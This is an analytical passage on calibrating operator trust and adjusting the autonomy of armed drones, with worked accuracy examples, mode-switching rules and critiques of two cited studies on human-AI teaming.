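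Correction changes the drone's performance, so the operator's trust should also change, but only after new tests show what the correction achieved. During the mission, correction is usually limited to simpler changes, such as telling the drone to ignore vehicles near farms.

The operator can also reduce the drone's independence. Suppose its "hostile" reports are right 85 percent of the time in the current conditions, and the operator needs 90 percent to let it strike unchecked. After the mistake, the operator's estimate of the drone's accuracy drops to 70 percent. Raising the estimate back to 85 percent would restore calibration. Restoring enough trust for the operator to let the drone strike unchecked would require an estimate of at least 90 percent, which is higher than the drone's actual accuracy.

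If the drone has to ask for approval instead, the operator can reject wrong reports before they lead to strikes. If the operator catches three of every four wrong reports and rejects no correct ones, then 85 correct reports and about four wrong ones out of 100 lead to strikes, so about 96 percent of the strikes are right. The drone is no more accurate, and the operator still estimates its accuracy at 85 percent, but the mission can continue because it now requires less trust in the drone.

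Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, build a wider proposal on this. They criticise research for concentrating on how to repair trust after a failure, and suggest aiming for trust that is good enough for the task. A team can raise its trust, dampen it when a robot is becoming a poor match for the task, or take more control so that less trust is needed. They also point out that the trust required can change while a robot's abilities stay the same. A team may trust a robot enough to watch a building but not enough to let it choose between watching the building and helping a civilian leave.

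This is a better aim than maximal trust, but sufficient trust may not be calibrated. A crew may trust a poor drone enough to complete a mission that kills the wrong people. Dampening trust guards against this only if somebody has a separate estimate of how well the drone is performing. Webb and Hunt also recommend "trust priming", or shaping people's ideas about a robot before a mission to make good outcomes more likely. Priming would improve calibration if it explained where the robot is likely to fail, but it could easily produce over-trust if it mainly made people comfortable.

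Their framework would estimate trust during the mission from signs such as eye movements and how closely people and robots synchronise their movements. Measuring synchronised movement may be useful when firefighters search a building beside a robot, but it would be of little use for a drone operator at a desk several kilometres away. The framework is a proposal that combines several ideas, and experiments on one of its measures do not show that the whole framework would work in combat.

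### Fixed or adjustable independence

A drone's degree of independence can stay fixed throughout a mission, or people and software can change it as conditions change. If it is fixed, the operator has to learn one division of work and decide before launch whether it suits the whole mission. If the drone always asks for approval, the operator knows that silence means no strike. But a fixed division of work wastes the operator's attention in easy conditions, such as over open sea, or provides too little supervision in hard ones, such as near a village.

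Adjustable independence could put a person's attention where it is most useful. The drone might attack by itself on open ground but ask for approval within 500 metres of houses. However, the operator then has to know which arrangement applies at each moment, what will change it, and whether the last order changed it. The directive's rule that the interface should make clear who performs which action becomes much harder to satisfy when the division of tasks can change several times an hour. An operator who wrongly thinks the drone is waiting for approval may feel no need to watch it, as the Patriot crews' experience with launchers on standby suggests.

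Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before the mission on the conditions for such changes and on when people, software or both can trigger them. This is sensible because an operator who has four seconds to judge an image cannot also work out a new division of labour. Teams can also rehearse a clear rule, and investigators can later check whether the drone followed it.

The rule also has to avoid constant switching between modes. Suppose a drone needs the operator's approval to act whenever its software estimates that dust hides more than 30 percent of the picture. If the estimate moves between 29 and 31 percent, the drone could change modes every few seconds. Requiring the estimate to fall below 20 percent before the drone can act without approval again would prevent most of this. The operator should also confirm any increase in autonomy, because a mistaken increase could lead to a strike,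 while a mistaken reduction usually causes a delay.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated what happens when independence depends partly on trust. In their scenario, a person and an AI system planned a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city and weighed its military advantage against harm to civilians. The AI system's authority changed at a rate of

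0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the start, trust was 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35. The terms for awareness and uncertainty were each 0.0875 and cancelled out, so only trust raised the system's authority. This rule is questionable for a weapon because it gives the system more authority when the operator trusts it too much, whereas adjusting its independence should limit the damage from such mistakes. Recent verified performance, where available, would be a safer input than trust.

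In the simulation, the system's authority rose slowly for the first 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed under the high uncertainty, too fast for the oversight process to reduce authority gradually, so the system lost its authority abruptly. The simulated military advantage fell below zero while expected civilian harm stayed high. The simulation had no human participants, and one of its equations seems to contradict the text. As printed, the equation reduces a person's workload most when they do most of the work by hand. The results therefore do not show how real planners would behave, but a sudden loss of machine authority is a plausible problem that designers should test for.

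For a drone operator, the weather could cause the sudden change. Suppose six drones are attacking independently when dust reaches them all, and each switches to asking for approval. By the formula above, the operator would need 29 seconds' warning to handle six requests at once. Maathuis and Cools include a safeguard that reduces the AI system's authority and slows the arrival of new tasks when the person's workload becomes too high. Slowing the tasks is essential because reducing the system's authority gives the person more decisions to make. In this example, five of the drones should break off and circle while the operator checks the sixth.
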